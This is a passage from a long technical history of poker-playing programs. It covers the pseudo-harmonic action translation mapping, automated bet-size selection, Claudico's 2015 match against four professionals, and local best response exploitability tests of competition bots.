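*f*(*x*) = (*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)).

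For a bet of 0.75 pots between known sizes of 0.5 and 1, the probability of treating the bet as the lower size is (0.25 × 1.5)/(0.5 × 1.75), or 0.43. The program calls two thirds of the time when it treats the bet as half the pot and half the time when it treats it as the full pot, so it calls 4/7 of the time overall (57.1%), which is the correct rate. Alberta's soft rule gives the lower size a probability of 0.40, for an overall calling rate of 56.7%. The two rules differ little when the known sizes are this close together.

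When the known sizes are far apart, it matters a great deal. The program is equally likely to choose either reading when

*x* = 2(1 + *A*)(1 + *B*)/(2 + *A* + *B*) − 1,

which is the harmonic mean of 1 + *A* and 1 + *B*, minus one. For *A* = 1 and *B* = 20, this is about 2.65 pots. The geometric rules put the halfway point at 4.47 and the arithmetic midpoint is 10.5. The new mapping puts it lower because the correct calling rate drops quickly at first, from 50% against a pot-sized bet to 27% against 2.65 pots, and then levels off. It is 9% at 10.5 pots and 5% at 20.

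The clairvoyance game is simple enough to calculate how much each rule loses. Suppose the bettor can bet any amount from 1 to 20 pots and knows the program's rule. Against hard geometric translation, the bettor bets 4.47 pots with a winning hand, gets called half the time and gains 2.24 pots on average. With a losing hand, the bettor bets slightly more, gets called one time in 21 and gains 0.74 pots on average. Averaged over both hands, the bettor earns 1.49 pots, compared with 0.48 in equilibrium, so the rule costs the program 1.01 pots per hand.

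| Translation rule, with known sizes of 1 and 20 pots | Halfway or switching point, in pots | Cost per hand, in pots |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, nearest size by distance | 10.5 | 2.38 |
| Hard, nearest size by ratio | 4.47 | 1.01 |
| Random, in proportion to distance | 10.5 | 0.96 |
| Alberta's soft translation | 4.47 | 0.17 |
| Pseudo-harmonic | 2.65 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is expected, since the formula comes from this game. The other rows are more informative. Choosing at random helps little if the probabilities are badly wrong, while Alberta's soft rule removes most of the loss even though it has no theory behind it.

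### Tests in small games and against competition programs

Johanson argued in 2013 that research on action translation needed a no-limit game that resembles hold'em but is small enough for researchers to measure a strategy's exploitability exactly.

Ganzfried and Sandholm found that their mapping was significantly less exploitable than the earlier ones. They also compared the rules in full hold'em against programs from the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the new mapping was competitive with the old ones. They present this as evidence that protecting against a worst-case opponent sacrifices little performance against ordinary ones. Ganzfried later made the stronger claim that the mapping had also outperformed the best earlier rule against hold'em programs. The original paper's claim is safer, because a better rule has few chances to gain an advantage against an opponent that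 isn't trying to exploit translation, as the Alberta experiments had already found.

The mapping quickly became the standard choice. In *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* (2015), Brown and Sandholm described it as the best-performing technique developed so far. In 2018 Brown and colleagues still used it as the baseline for a newer method, comparing the two on a bet of 0.75 times the pot when the known sizes were 0.5 and 1 times the pot.

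### Better play from a worse model

Ganzfried and Sandholm also found several paradoxes. In one, a program improves when its simplified game includes bad bet sizes and leaves out optimal ones.

In the clairvoyance game, for example, a perfect bettor with 20 pots to bet never bets any other amount, yet a model with room for two sizes can do better without 20. If a program uses hard geometric translation and reads anything above its largest known size as that size, its cost per hand is 1.01 pots when it knows bets of 1 and 20 pots, but 0.72 when it knows bets of 1 and 12.

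The program now switches between the two readings at 3.46 pots instead of 4.47, which lowers the largest bet it treats as pot-sized. Bluffs just above the switch also earn less, because the program now treats them as bets of 12 pots, which it calls more often than bets of 20. Bets above 12 pots are now off-tree, and the program calls them too often, but the mistake is small. With a winning hand, an opponent earns 1.54 pots by betting 20 pots, compared with up to 1.73 by betting at the switching point.

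Adding a bad size can help for the same reason. With sizes of 1, 4.47 and 20 pots, the program's cost falls to 0.64, even though a perfect bettor would never bet 4.47 pots. The program uses each size both as a bet it can make and as a reference point for interpreting the opponent's bets, and the best size for one use may be a poor choice for the other.

A finer model can produce a worse strategy for reasons other than translation. Kroer and Sandholm (2015) point out in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games* that even the best equilibrium of a finer model can be more exploitable in the real game than the worst equilibrium of a coarser one. This doesn't happen when a single decision-maker faces a fixed environment.

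### What the derivation leaves out

The argument for the formula relies on the caller's equilibrium rate of 1/(1 + *x*), but for most bets equilibrium doesn't require that rate. In equilibrium the bettor never bets less than the whole stack, *n*, so the caller only has to make smaller bets unattractive. Ganzfried proves that any calling rate from 1/(1 + *x*) up to *n*/(*x*(1 + *n*)), or 1 if that is smaller, does this. A lower rate makes bluffing with *x* profitable, and a higher rate makes *x* a better bet than *n* with a winning hand.

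With stacks of two pots, for instance, the caller may call a pot-sized bet anywhere between half and two thirds of the time. Suppose a program has strategies only for a check, which counts as a bet of zero that it always calls, and a bet of two pots, which it calls a third of the time. The pseudo-harmonic mapping maps a pot-sized bet to a check with probability 1/4. Any probability from 1/4 to 1/2 would keep the program in equilibrium, including the 1/2 given by simple distance.

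Ganzfried defends the lower limit by arguing that an opponent who bets one pot probably believes it is the best size. The sensible reply is then the equilibrium of a game in which the opponent can only check or bet one pot, where the calling rate is exactly 1/2. He then proposes a different principle, which assumes the opponent is as rational as possible apart from having made this bet, and which selects a calling rate of 5/9. Under this principle, the program in the example would read the bet as a check a third of the time. The formula is therefore one of several defensible choices, and Ganzfried, who co-authored it, now prefers another in the game it was derived from.

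The assumption of a perfectly informed bettor limits the mapping less than it seems to. The program mixes its blueprint's responses to *A* and *B*, which already account for both players' ranges, rather than always calling at a rate of 1/(1 + *x*). Under Ganzfried and Chiswick's rule of thumb, for example, a range advantage of 0.7 lowers the calling rate by 10 percentage points at every bet size. Mixing the two responses with pseudo-harmonic probabilities then gives a calling rate of 47% against a bet of 0.75 pots, the same as applying the rule directly. A problem arises when the bettor's range depends on the size of the bet. If an opponent bets 0.75 pots only with very strong hands, no mixture of responses to other sizes will reflect that.

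The single betting round is a bigger problem, because in hold'em a call on an earlier round leads to more betting in a larger pot. More realistic models often have only one betting round too. *Continuous Poker* replaces cards with continuous hand strengths, and *Limit Continuous Poker* (2026) adds minimum and maximum bets, but both games end after one round.

If an opponent bets 2.65 pots, the pseudo-harmonic mapping treats the bet as 1 pot or 20 pots with equal probability. After the program calls, the real pot is 6.3 times its original size, but the program plays the rest of the hand as if it were 3 or 41 times that size. The mapping gives the right average calling rate for the first bet, but neither assumed pot size leads to a suitable strategy for later bets. Ganzfried concludes that any mapping will leave the program with the wrong pot size, because a model that a computer can solve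 must have gaps between its bet sizes. Schmid is harsher, calling soft translation "just a Band-Aid on a bullet wound". In 2017 Brown and Sandholm measured an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/h for the pseudo-harmonic mapping in a reduced version of hold'em, about twice what a player loses by always folding.

### Choosing the sizes by computer

If gaps between known sizes cause the damage, choosing better sizes is another remedy. Most programs of the period used sizes their designers had picked by hand. In *Automated Action Abstraction of Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games*, Hawkin, Holte and Szafron (2011) separated the problem of choosing sizes from that of translating missing ones, but noted that the two affect each other.

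Their method adds an extra player for each decision point where someone can bet. The main player decides only whether to bet. The extra player, who can't see any private cards, then secretly chooses a low or high size. Both receive the same payoff. If the extra player picks the high size *H* with probability *P* and the low size *L* otherwise, the main players' average winnings are the same as with a single bet of (1 − *P*)*L* + *PH*. Solving the larger game therefore finds a bet size and a strategy together.

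They tested this on Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player holds one card. In the simplest version, only the first player can bet. That player's profit from a bet of *s* pots is *s*(1 − *s*)/(6(1 + *s*)), which is highest at *s* = √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and falls to zero for the popular pot-sized bet. The algorithm found the 0.414 bet. In the full game, where both players can bet and raise, it found the correct opening bets of 0.252 pots for the first player and 0.542 for the second. In Leduc hold'em with stacks of 400 antes, the sizes it chose earned significantly more than the usual pot-sized and all-in bets.

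These sizes improve the program's own betting but give little indication of how much an opponent can win with other sizes, and the algorithm came with no proof that it converges. Kroer and Sandholm gave the first general bounds on that loss. Their result applies when every bet in a range leads to the same pattern of later choices and only the payoffs change. A program solves the game for a finite set of bets and treats every other bet as the bet in that set assigned to it. If the bets don't affect the probabilities of chance events, no player can gain more by deviating than twice the largest payoff error this substitution causes. When the error grows in proportion to the distance between a bet and its substitute, spacing the sizes evenly gives the best bound.

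In the clairvoyance game with known sizes of 1 and 20 pots, a bet can be up to 9.5 pots from the nearest known size, so the bound is 19 pots per hand, about eight times the actual cost of 2.38 pots. Lowering the bound to a tenth of a pot would take 190 sizes between 1 and 20 pots, and no one could solve hold'em with that many sizes at every decision. Hold'em also fits the conditions only loosely, since a larger bet leaves fewer chips for later rounds.

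Brown and Sandholm's 2015 method starts with very few bet sizes and adds others while CFR is running. It estimates the accumulated regret for sizes outside the model. Regret for sizes in the model grows roughly with the square root of the number of iterations, while regret for a useful missing size grows in direct proportion to that number and eventually becomes larger. The program adds the missing size once the expected gain justifies the slower iterations.

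To avoid starting again, the program treats the new size as if it had always been available but never chosen. It solves a small auxiliary game to work out how the opponent should have responded, and it gives earlier iterations less weight if the new size adds too much regret. The resulting strategy converges to an equilibrium of the full game even if there are infinitely many possible bets, which neither the pseudo-harmonic mapping nor any fixed set of sizes can guarantee.

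They tested it on a version of Leduc hold'em in which players can bet any amount from 1% to 100% of the pot. For comparison, they solved three fixed models. The smallest had only the minimum and maximum bets, the next added a bet of 1/3 of the pot, and the largest also included 1/7 and 3/5. They chose these extra sizes with the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Each is the halfway point between its neighbours under the mapping, if the minimum bet counts as zero. They also used the mapping to translate bets missing from a model when they measured exploitability.

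The best version of the adaptive method was less exploitable than all three fixed models at every stage, and it kept improving after they stopped. But Leduc is a tiny game, and the guarantee applies as the program keeps running and adding bet sizes. A hold'em program with limited time and memory would still have to stop with some sizes missing, and would need a rule for interpreting bets of those sizes.

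## Claudico against four professionals, 2015

Until 2015 the Carnegie Mellon group had tested its no-limit programs only against other programs, most of which played fixed strategies. That spring its latest program, Claudico, played four of the best specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em and lost. Claudico used the pseudo-harmonic mapping to translate bets. Ganzfried, who built it with Brown and Sandholm, describes two hands in which a translated bet left the program using the wrong pot size.

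### The match and its margin

The match ran from April 24 to May 8 at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Bjorn Li each played 20,000 hands of the standard version, with stacks of 20,000 chips. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers paired Polk with Les and Kim with Li and dealt each pair mirrored cards, so Claudico held the same cards against Les in one room as Polk held against Claudico in another. The chips had no cash value, but a prize fund of $100,000 paid each player more the further he finished ahead of the lowest scorer.

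The professionals won a combined 732,713 chips, a rate of 91.6 mbb/h. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) lists the individual scores.

| Player | Chips won from Claudico | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bjorn Li | 529,033 | 265 mbb/h |
| Doug Polk | 213,671 | 107 mbb/h |
| Dong Kim | 70,491 | 35 mbb/h |
| Jason Les | −80,482 | −40 mbb/h |
| All four | 732,713 | 91.6 mbb/h |

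Individual scores still depend heavily on the cards, so each pair's combined score is more informative. Kim and Li together beat the program by about 150 mbb/h, and Polk and Les together beat it by about 33 mbb/h.

The overall result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level. For a two-sided test, that implies a standard error of roughly 47 to 56 mbb/h, so the true human advantage could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about twice the measured one.

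According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Man bests machine in two-week poker tourney at Rivers Casino*, Sandholm called the result a statistical draw and noted that the players had bet $170 million in total. Polk answered that the match was fairly close but he wouldn't call it a tie. Statistical significance depends on how much the results vary from hand to hand, so the total amount bet doesn't settle the question. Ganzfried more usefully compares the result with two challenge matches between professionals, each over 15,000 hands. Kim had beaten Nick Frame by 138.7 mbb/h, and Polk had beaten Ben Sulsky by 246.7. Claudico lost at a lower rate than Frame or Sulsky.

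### Translation before the river, solving on it

Claudico was an improved version of Tartanian7, the winner of the 2014 computer competition. Its designers chose the bet sizes by hand, from a tenth of the pot in some situations up to all-in, and ran CFR for several months on 961 processor cores to compute the blueprint. Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) describe in *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing* how they sorted the 1,755 distinct flops into 60 groups and had each of 60 machines handle the play after one group. The finished strategy took up about two terabytes.

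On the first three betting rounds, Claudico applied the pseudo-harmonic mapping to any bet size missing from the blueprint. Ganzfried gives the example of a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500 when the nearest sizes in the blueprint are a check and a quarter of the pot. The program treats the bet as a check with probability 1/6 and as a quarter-pot bet otherwise. If it then calls, the real pot is 700, while the pot in the blueprint is 500 or 750.

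On the river, Claudico instead used subgame solving, which means computing a new strategy during play for the part of the game that has been reached. *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) describes the procedure. The program first works out both players' ranges from the betting so far by applying Bayes' rule to the blueprint. It then groups hands by equity, the chance of winning plus half the chance of tying against the opponent's range. Finally, it finds an exact equilibrium for the rest of the hand, using those groups and a limited set of bet sizes, and starting from the real pot and stacks. This form of subgame solving is unsafe because it assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far.

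Ganzfried and Sandholm used the solver on the river because CFR rarely samples any particular river position, so the blueprint is least accurate there. The solver significantly improved results against the best programs from the 2013 competition.

It also removed any error in the pot, but only once the river began. The ranges still depended on how the program had translated the earlier bets. Brown told Pempus in *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max* that Claudico didn't recompute its strategy each time an opponent bet on the river. It therefore still had no exact response to a river bet between the sizes it had solved for.

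### Two hands with the wrong pot

Both of the hands that Ganzfried describes ended before the river, so the solver never ran.

In one hand, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit against a pair of nines. The two players raised each other before the flop, and the mapping translated one of the human's raises to a smaller size. The program then took its actions from a part of the blueprint where the pot was too small. When it folded to the last raise, it had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, but its position in the blueprint corresponded to having put in about 7,000.

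If the last raise was all-in, which fits Ganzfried's figures, a call would make the final pot 40,000 chips. In the blueprint's position, calling costs 13,000 chips, so a call must win 13,000/40,000, or 32.5%, of the time to break even. In the real hand, calling cost 10,000 chips, so a call had to win only 25% of the time.

Ganzfried estimates that Claudico's hand would beat the pair of nines about 33% of the time. At that rate, calling would have earned 0.33 × 40,000 − 10,000 = 3,200 chips more than folding, or 32 big blinds. With the blueprint's figures, the gain would have been 200 chips. The opponent's range would also include higher pairs and better aces, so folding was sensible for a pot of the recorded size. In the real pot, folding was a mistake with any hand that had more than a 25% chance of winning.

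In the other hand, Claudico held a king and a ten. By the turn it had a pair with the highest shared card and needed one more diamond for a flush (five cards of one suit). The human held the ace of diamonds and a two, which gave him no pair but a chance at a better flush. He went all-in, and Claudico folded the better hand after putting in about three quarters of its stack. Calling would have cost about 5,000 chips for a chance to win 35,000, so Claudico needed to win only 12.5% of the time to break even.

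The error had begun on the flop, where the human made a raise slightly smaller than the smallest one in the blueprint. The program randomly mapped it to a call rather than to that smallest raise, an outcome with a probability of only about 3%, and played on as if the pot held far fewer chips than it did. If the smallest raise in the blueprint was half the pot, for example, a probability of 3% corresponds to a raise of about 0.478 pots.

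After the match, Ganzfried reviewed the log files of both hands with Polk, who agreed that each fold would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size in the blueprint. The two folds gave up about 25,000 chips, or 3.4% of the final margin, so they illustrate a weakness but account for little of the defeat.

### How the error grows

Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the off-tree problem. In their example, the pot is 5,000 chips, each player has 17,500 left, and the simplified game contains bets of 5,000 and 17,500. The opponent bets 10,000. With the pseudo-harmonic mapping, the program treats this as a bet of 5,000 with probability 0.4. If it calls, the blueprint's position has a pot of 15,000 and remaining stacks of 12,500, while the real pot is 25,000 and the stacks are 7,500.

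Suppose the opponent goes all-in on the next round. The real bet is 0.3 pots, so the minimum defense frequency is 77% of hands. In the blueprint, the bet is 0.83 pots, so the frequency is 55%. If the program continues with only 55% of its hands, an opponent who bluffs wins 25,000 chips 45% of the time and loses 7,500 otherwise. Ignoring the cards still to come, the bluff earns an average of about 7,300 chips, or 73 big blinds.

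The gap can widen even if the program misreads no further bets, because it sizes its own bets as fractions of the pot. Suppose a misread raise leaves a real pot of 1,000 and a blueprint pot of 600. On each of the next two rounds, the program bets two thirds of the real pot and the opponent calls. Each bet and call multiplies both pots by 7/3. After two rounds the real pot is about 5,400 and the blueprint's is about 3,300, so an error of 400 chips has grown to nearly 2,200.

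A better mapping would only change how often each misreading occurs. In Ganzfried and Sandholm's example, the actual pot after a call is 25,000, but the blueprint's pot is either 15,000 or 40,000, whatever probabilities the mapping uses.

Adjusting the program's own bets, as Alberta's programs did, can give the opponent better odds to call. In the same example, suppose the blueprint's next action is a bet of 10,000 into its pot of 15,000. If the program bets 5,000 instead and the opponent calls, the real pot becomes 35,000 with 2,500 left in each stack, exactly as in the blueprint. However, the opponent now pays 5,000 for a chance to win 30,000, and needs to win 14% of the time instead of 29%. Many hands that should fold to the blueprint's bet can therefore call at a profit. Ganzfried objects that the method corrects the pot by making the program take an action it would otherwise avoid.

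Solving from the real pot avoids that problem, and Ganzfried suggested doing the same in earlier rounds. The obstacle was computing time. Brown told Pempus that starting on the turn, as the group's next program did, took about 1,000 times as much computation as Claudico's river solver.

### What the professionals noticed and tried

The professionals had seen Tartanian7 play before the match. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015), they played from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m. during the match, and on many nights stayed up several more hours to study the day's hands for weaknesses. At the halfway point, Polk said he took notes whenever the program made a move he hadn't expected (Walters and Watts, *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"*, 2015).

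Carnegie Mellon ran its supercomputer throughout the match to improve Claudico's approximation of an equilibrium, but the program didn't track how its opponents played. The professionals could therefore repeat a profitable play without the program adapting to it. Les later said in Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* that he didn't have to care how ridiculous his strategy looked, as he would have against a human.

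Les gave the clearest account of the bet sizes in an interview a few weeks after the match (Pempus 2015, *Jason Les*). He said that the team used "weird bet sizes all over the place" once they had found what would confuse the program. He also explained that Claudico had strategies for bets of a quarter, a half, three quarters, one and 1.25 times the pot, "and so on", and rounded anything in between up or down.

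So the professionals did make off-tree bets on purpose, but a single bet could do only modest damage where the known sizes were as close together as Les describes. If the program treats a bet of 0.6 pots as 0.5 and calls, the blueprint's pot is 2 times the original and the real pot is 2.2 times. Some gaps were wider, since the program's record of its own chips was off by almost 3,000 in the hand with the ace and four.

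The two hands look more like accidents. The players couldn't control the random draw, and a raise just below a known size is a poor way to attack the mapping, because the program interprets it almost correctly 97% of the time. But someone who keeps making off-tree bets will cause more of these errors, including expensive ones. Ganzfried warns that such rare mistakes can add up to a significant liability against opponents who know about them and try to cause them. From an interview Polk gave and their later conversations, he gathered that Polk considered this Claudico's biggest weakness.

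Posters on the Two Plus Two poker forum also singled out these hands in a thread about the match, which had reached 1,609 posts by late September 2015. The players' public accounts may be less complete. At the closing press conference, Li said there wasn't much they could share with the researchers, because they might come back for another match.

### Large bluffs and weak limps

Claudico also had weaknesses unrelated to misreading bets. In a third hand from the forum thread, it bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700 when three of the shared cards were spades and it held none.

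Very large bluffs can be correct, as in the clairvoyance game, but the choice of bluffing hand matters a lot. A bluff of 19,000 into 1,700 breaks even if the opponent calls 8.2% of the time, and each percentage point of calls above that costs the bettor 207 chips on average. At that size, the opponent calls only with the strongest hands, so a bluffer wants to hold a card that makes those hands less likely.

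A blocker is a card in a player's hand that reduces the number of strong hands the opponent can hold. With three spades on the table, the other ten spades form 45 two-card combinations that make a flush. If the bluffer holds one of the ten, only 36 are left. Claudico's river solver couldn't make proper use of this because it grouped hands by equity. A worthless hand with a spade and one without have almost the same equity, so the solver put them in the same group and bluffed with both equally often.

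The professionals used blockers against Claudico. Les explained that when he held the card needed for the best possible flush, he called more of Claudico's large bets because it couldn't have that flush. He described catching these bluffs as "the big deal". Ganzfried and his colleagues saw the problem and removed the largest bets from the solver partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' analysis, Claudico had been making a profit on those bets. Polk still thought river play was the strongest part of the program, and Les also found it hard to play against.

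The other weakness was limping, which means calling the big blind as the first player to act instead of raising or folding. Claudico, whose name is Latin for "I limp", did this with close to 10% of its hands. According to Les, it limped with too many bad hands, and Brown told Pempus that raising these limps had been a big part of the humans' winning margin. Ganzfried, however, had concluded from talking to the players in 2015 that Claudico seemed to have made an overall profit with the hands it limped. Both could be true if the program won chips with those hands but would have won more by playing some of them differently. Polk emphasized the misread pots, Les emphasized the bluffs and Brown emphasized the limps, but none of them gave a figure in chips.

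## Local best response tests of competition bots, 2016

In 2016 Lisý and Bowling directly measured how much poker programs lose by misreading bets and by grouping hands, two losses that match results such as Claudico's couldn't separate. They built a simple attacking program, ran it with different sets of bets against leading bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, and recorded its winnings. The bots lost several times more than a player who folds every hand would, and most of the loss came from grouping hands.

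### Why nobody could compute the exact figure

The usual best response calculation visits every state of the game once. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) estimated that this would take ten years for limit hold'em at three billion states per second. They cut the work to 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors. Their method groups the states that look identical to an observer who sees no private cards, so it can look up the bot's strategy once per group and reuse it for up to 1,326 hands that the best-responding player might hold.

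Such savings are far from enough for no-limit hold'em, which by Johanson's count has about 6.3 × 10^164 states, roughly 2 × 10^147 times as many as the limit game. Researchers can sometimes calculate a best response inside a bot's simplified game, which is much smaller. But that calculation leaves out every off-tree bet, so it doesn't measure any loss from translation.

### How the attacker chooses a bet

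Lisý and Bowling's attacker, local best response, has access to the bot's strategy but not its cards. At the start of a hand, it gives equal probability to all 1,225 two-card hands the bot could hold. After each action by the bot, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the bot would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the bot's exact range without grouping hands.

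The attacker then scores its options, counting a fold as zero. Let *P* be the pot, including any bet the attacker faces, and *c* the amount it must add to call. If it wins with probability *w* when nobody bets again, then

value of calling = *wP* − (1 − *w*)*c*.

To score a raise of *a* chips on top of the call, it looks up how often the bot would fold each of its hands. This gives an overall chance of a fold, *f*, and a new range made up of the hands that continue. If the attacker beats that range with probability *w*′, then

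value of raising = *fP* + (1 − *f*)[*w*′(*P* + *a*) − (1 − *w*′)(*c* + *a*)].

It takes the option with the highest value, or folds if no option is worth more than zero. Both formulas assume that the players check to the showdown after this decision, unless the bot folds at once.

Suppose the pot is 1,000 chips on the turn and the bot checks. Before the check, the bot is equally likely to have a strong, medium or weak hand. It checks all its medium hands, half of its strong hands and half of its weak hands, so its range after checking is 1/4 strong, 1/2 medium and 1/4 weak. The attacker's hand wins 10% of the time against strong hands, 30% against medium and 80% against weak, which averages 37.5% over this range.

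The blueprint folds every weak hand and half the medium ones to a pot-sized bet. The bot uses hard translation and treats a 300-chip bet as pot-sized, so it folds the same hands to that bet.

| Option | Chance that the bot folds | Chance of winning if called | Value in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | – | 37.5% | 375 |
| Bet 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 300 |
| Bet 300 | 50% | 20% | 510 |

The last value is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 1,300 − 0.8 × 300). The attacker bets 300. It has no information about translation rules and finds the weakness by testing how the bot would respond to each size. If it could only bet the pot, it would check.

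The figure of 510 is rough, because the bot may well bet on the river. A bad estimate can lead the attacker to a bad choice, but it can't inflate the result, which is the average number of chips the attacker actually wins over many hands. Since the attacker plays legal poker, on average it can't win more than a best response would, so its winnings are a lower bound on what the bot loses to its worst opponent.

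### A trial against a bot that always calls

Lisý and Bowling first tried the method on a bot that calls every bet. The best response is to wait until all the cards are out and go all-in with the better half of hands, which win three quarters of the time. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this earns 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand, or 50,000 mbb/h.

Local best response won only 34,000 mbb/h when it could bet in every round, because it went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, even when later cards could still change the outcome. It won 49,000 mbb/h when the researchers made it check or call through the first two rounds. They therefore ran many of the tests on real bots with local best response choosing its actions only on the turn and river.

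### The bots and the results

The tests covered four competition entries. Two were Alberta's Hyperborean programs from 2013 and 2014, and the other two were Slumbot and Act1, the second- and third-placed bots of 2016. All four combined card abstraction with action translation. A fifth bot, Full Cards, did not group hands, but its simplified game allowed only folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in. It also played with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200.

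The attacker's longest list of bet sizes had 55 fractions of the pot, plus all-in. The fractions run from 0.05 to about 95 times the pot, each 15% larger than the one before. The list has no exact pot-sized bet, and the nearest sizes are 0.94 and 1.08. Each result is an average over 100,000 hands, with every deal played from both seats. The table gives the attacker's winnings in mbb/h, with 95% confidence margins between 37 and 163.

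| Attacker's options | Rounds in which it chooses | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold, call | Turn, river | 1,006 | 608 | 496 | 390 | −819 |
| Also pot, all-in | Turn, river | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| The bot's own sizes | Turn, river | 4,743 | 4,789 | – | – | −536 |
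| 56 sizes | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 sizes | Turn, river | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Lisý and Bowling conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that each of the four competition bots has an exploitability above 3,180 mbb/h. That is more than four times the 750 mbb/h a player loses by always folding.

### Losses from cards and losses from bet sizes

An attacker that never bet, and so gave the bots no bet sizes to translate, still beat all four competition bots. It won more from Hyperborean 2013 than that bot would have lost by folding every hand.

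Adding the pot-sized and all-in bets raised the attacker's winnings to between 2,597 and 4,040 mbb/h. Hyperborean's simplified games included both sizes, as those of similar bots almost always do, so these bets should rarely have needed translation either. Lisý and Bowling attribute the losses to card abstraction, since recent competition bots had come close to an equilibrium of their own simplified games. The attacker works with the exact cards, so it can profit from errors like the one in Claudico's river solver, which bluffed equally often with and without a useful blocker.

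Comparing results for the bot's own bet sizes with results for the 56 sizes, nearly all of them off-tree, isolates the effect of translation. Against Hyperborean 2013, local best response won 319 mbb/h more with the 56 sizes, or about 7%. Against the 2014 version, it won 114 mbb/h less with them, which was within the margins of error. The researchers didn't know the exact sizes in Slumbot or Act1. Against Act1, local best response won 705 mbb/h more with the 56 sizes than with only pot and all-in bets, but some of that gain may have come from sizes in Act1's own menu.

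Schmid nevertheless attributes the attacker's success to "the translation issue". The table doesn't support this for the four bots that grouped hands. It also doesn't show that translation cost them only a few hundred mbb/h, because the gap between two lower bounds doesn't measure the loss. In its most successful runs, the attacker made off-tree bets only on the turn and river, while Claudico's costly misreadings began before the flop and on the flop.

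Full Cards loses 90 mbb/h to a full best response limited to the bot's four actions, but with hard translation it lost 2,403 mbb/h to local best response with 56 bet sizes allowed on the turn and river. That is more than three times the loss from always folding. A minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in were enough for local best response to win 1,849 mbb/h.

Soft translation reduced the loss to 1,981 ± 224 mbb/h. Because that rule chooses its interpretation of a bet at random, the attacker estimated the bot's probabilities by averaging ten samples at each decision. The bot's action came from a separate sample, to keep the attacker from learning which interpretation the bot had used.

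Johanson proposed a test game with two rounds, a 20-card deck and stacks of ten big blinds that would have isolated the losses from betting abstraction. Full Cards isolates them in much the same way in hold'em. It also shows why designers couldn't just stop grouping hands, because keeping every hand separate uses so much memory that only a few bet sizes fit. Full Cards filled almost two terabytes with two bet sizes and half the usual stack. Grouping hands gave the competition bots room for more sizes, but it also made them lose even more.

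Lisý and Bowling concluded that approximating an equilibrium closely would take "a substantial paradigm shift". DeepStack, which neither translates bets nor relies on a blueprint, beat the same attacker the following year.

### Reading a lower bound

A large win for the attacker proves that a bot is exploitable, but a loss is only weak evidence that the bot is hard to exploit. When limited to the bot's own bet sizes, the attacker lost 536 mbb/h to Full Cards, even though a best response wins 90 mbb/h.

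Giving the attacker more options can also reduce its winnings, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*. When local best response chose its actions in every round, it won less from both Hyperborean bots with 56 bet sizes than when it could only fold or call. Timbers and colleagues also tested the method in no-limit hold'em with only pot-sized and all-in bets, against a player that acts at random. It achieved 64.6% of the possible winnings, while an attacker they trained by reinforcement learning achieved 98.9%.

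In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) ran local best response against a newer Slumbot and won 1,388 mbb/h, about a third of the 4,020 that the same bets had won in 2016. Waiting for the turn no longer helped. Their own attacker won 1,774 from the same bot, so its true exploitability is higher than the local best response result.

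The test also requires help from a bot's developers, because the attacker has to look up what the bot would do with every possible hand. Lisý and Bowling approached the teams behind the top three bots of 2016, but the winning team couldn't support the test before the paper's deadline. *Baby Tartanian8* (Brown and Sandholm, 2016) explains that the winner's full strategy took 16 terabytes, while the competition allowed 200 gigabytes. To make it fit, the team kept a single action for each situation after the first betting round and discarded the probabilities. An attacker who knows such a strategy can rule out many hands after every action, and Lisý and Bowling expected the bot to be highly exploitable.

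Real opponents have no such access to a bot's strategy. Johanson and colleagues doubted that anyone who didn't already know a limit bot's strategy could win as much against it as a best response. The professionals, who had to find Claudico's weaknesses by playing against it, won 91.6 mbb/h. The thousands of mbb/h in the table are therefore not a forecast of a bot's losses in an ordinary match.

Matches also rank bots differently from local best response tests. Slumbot beat Act1 in the 2016 competition, although the attacker won less from Act1. The organizers had to rerun some of that year's matches because the extra ones, meant to separate the top four bots, had all used the same sequence of cards. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, reported a statistically significant corrected order of Baby Tartanian8, Slumbot and Act1. The margins were all under 24 mbb/h, less than a hundredth of what the attacker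 won from either of the two bots it could test.

The same pattern had already appeared in limit hold'em, with exact exploitability figures. In the 2010 limit competition, a Hyperborean program with an exploitability of 135 mbb/h lost narrowly to Rockhopper, whose exploitability was 300 mbb/h. PULPO, with an exploitability of 399 mbb/h, won that year's event for total winnings.

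## Libratus and nested subgame solving, 2017

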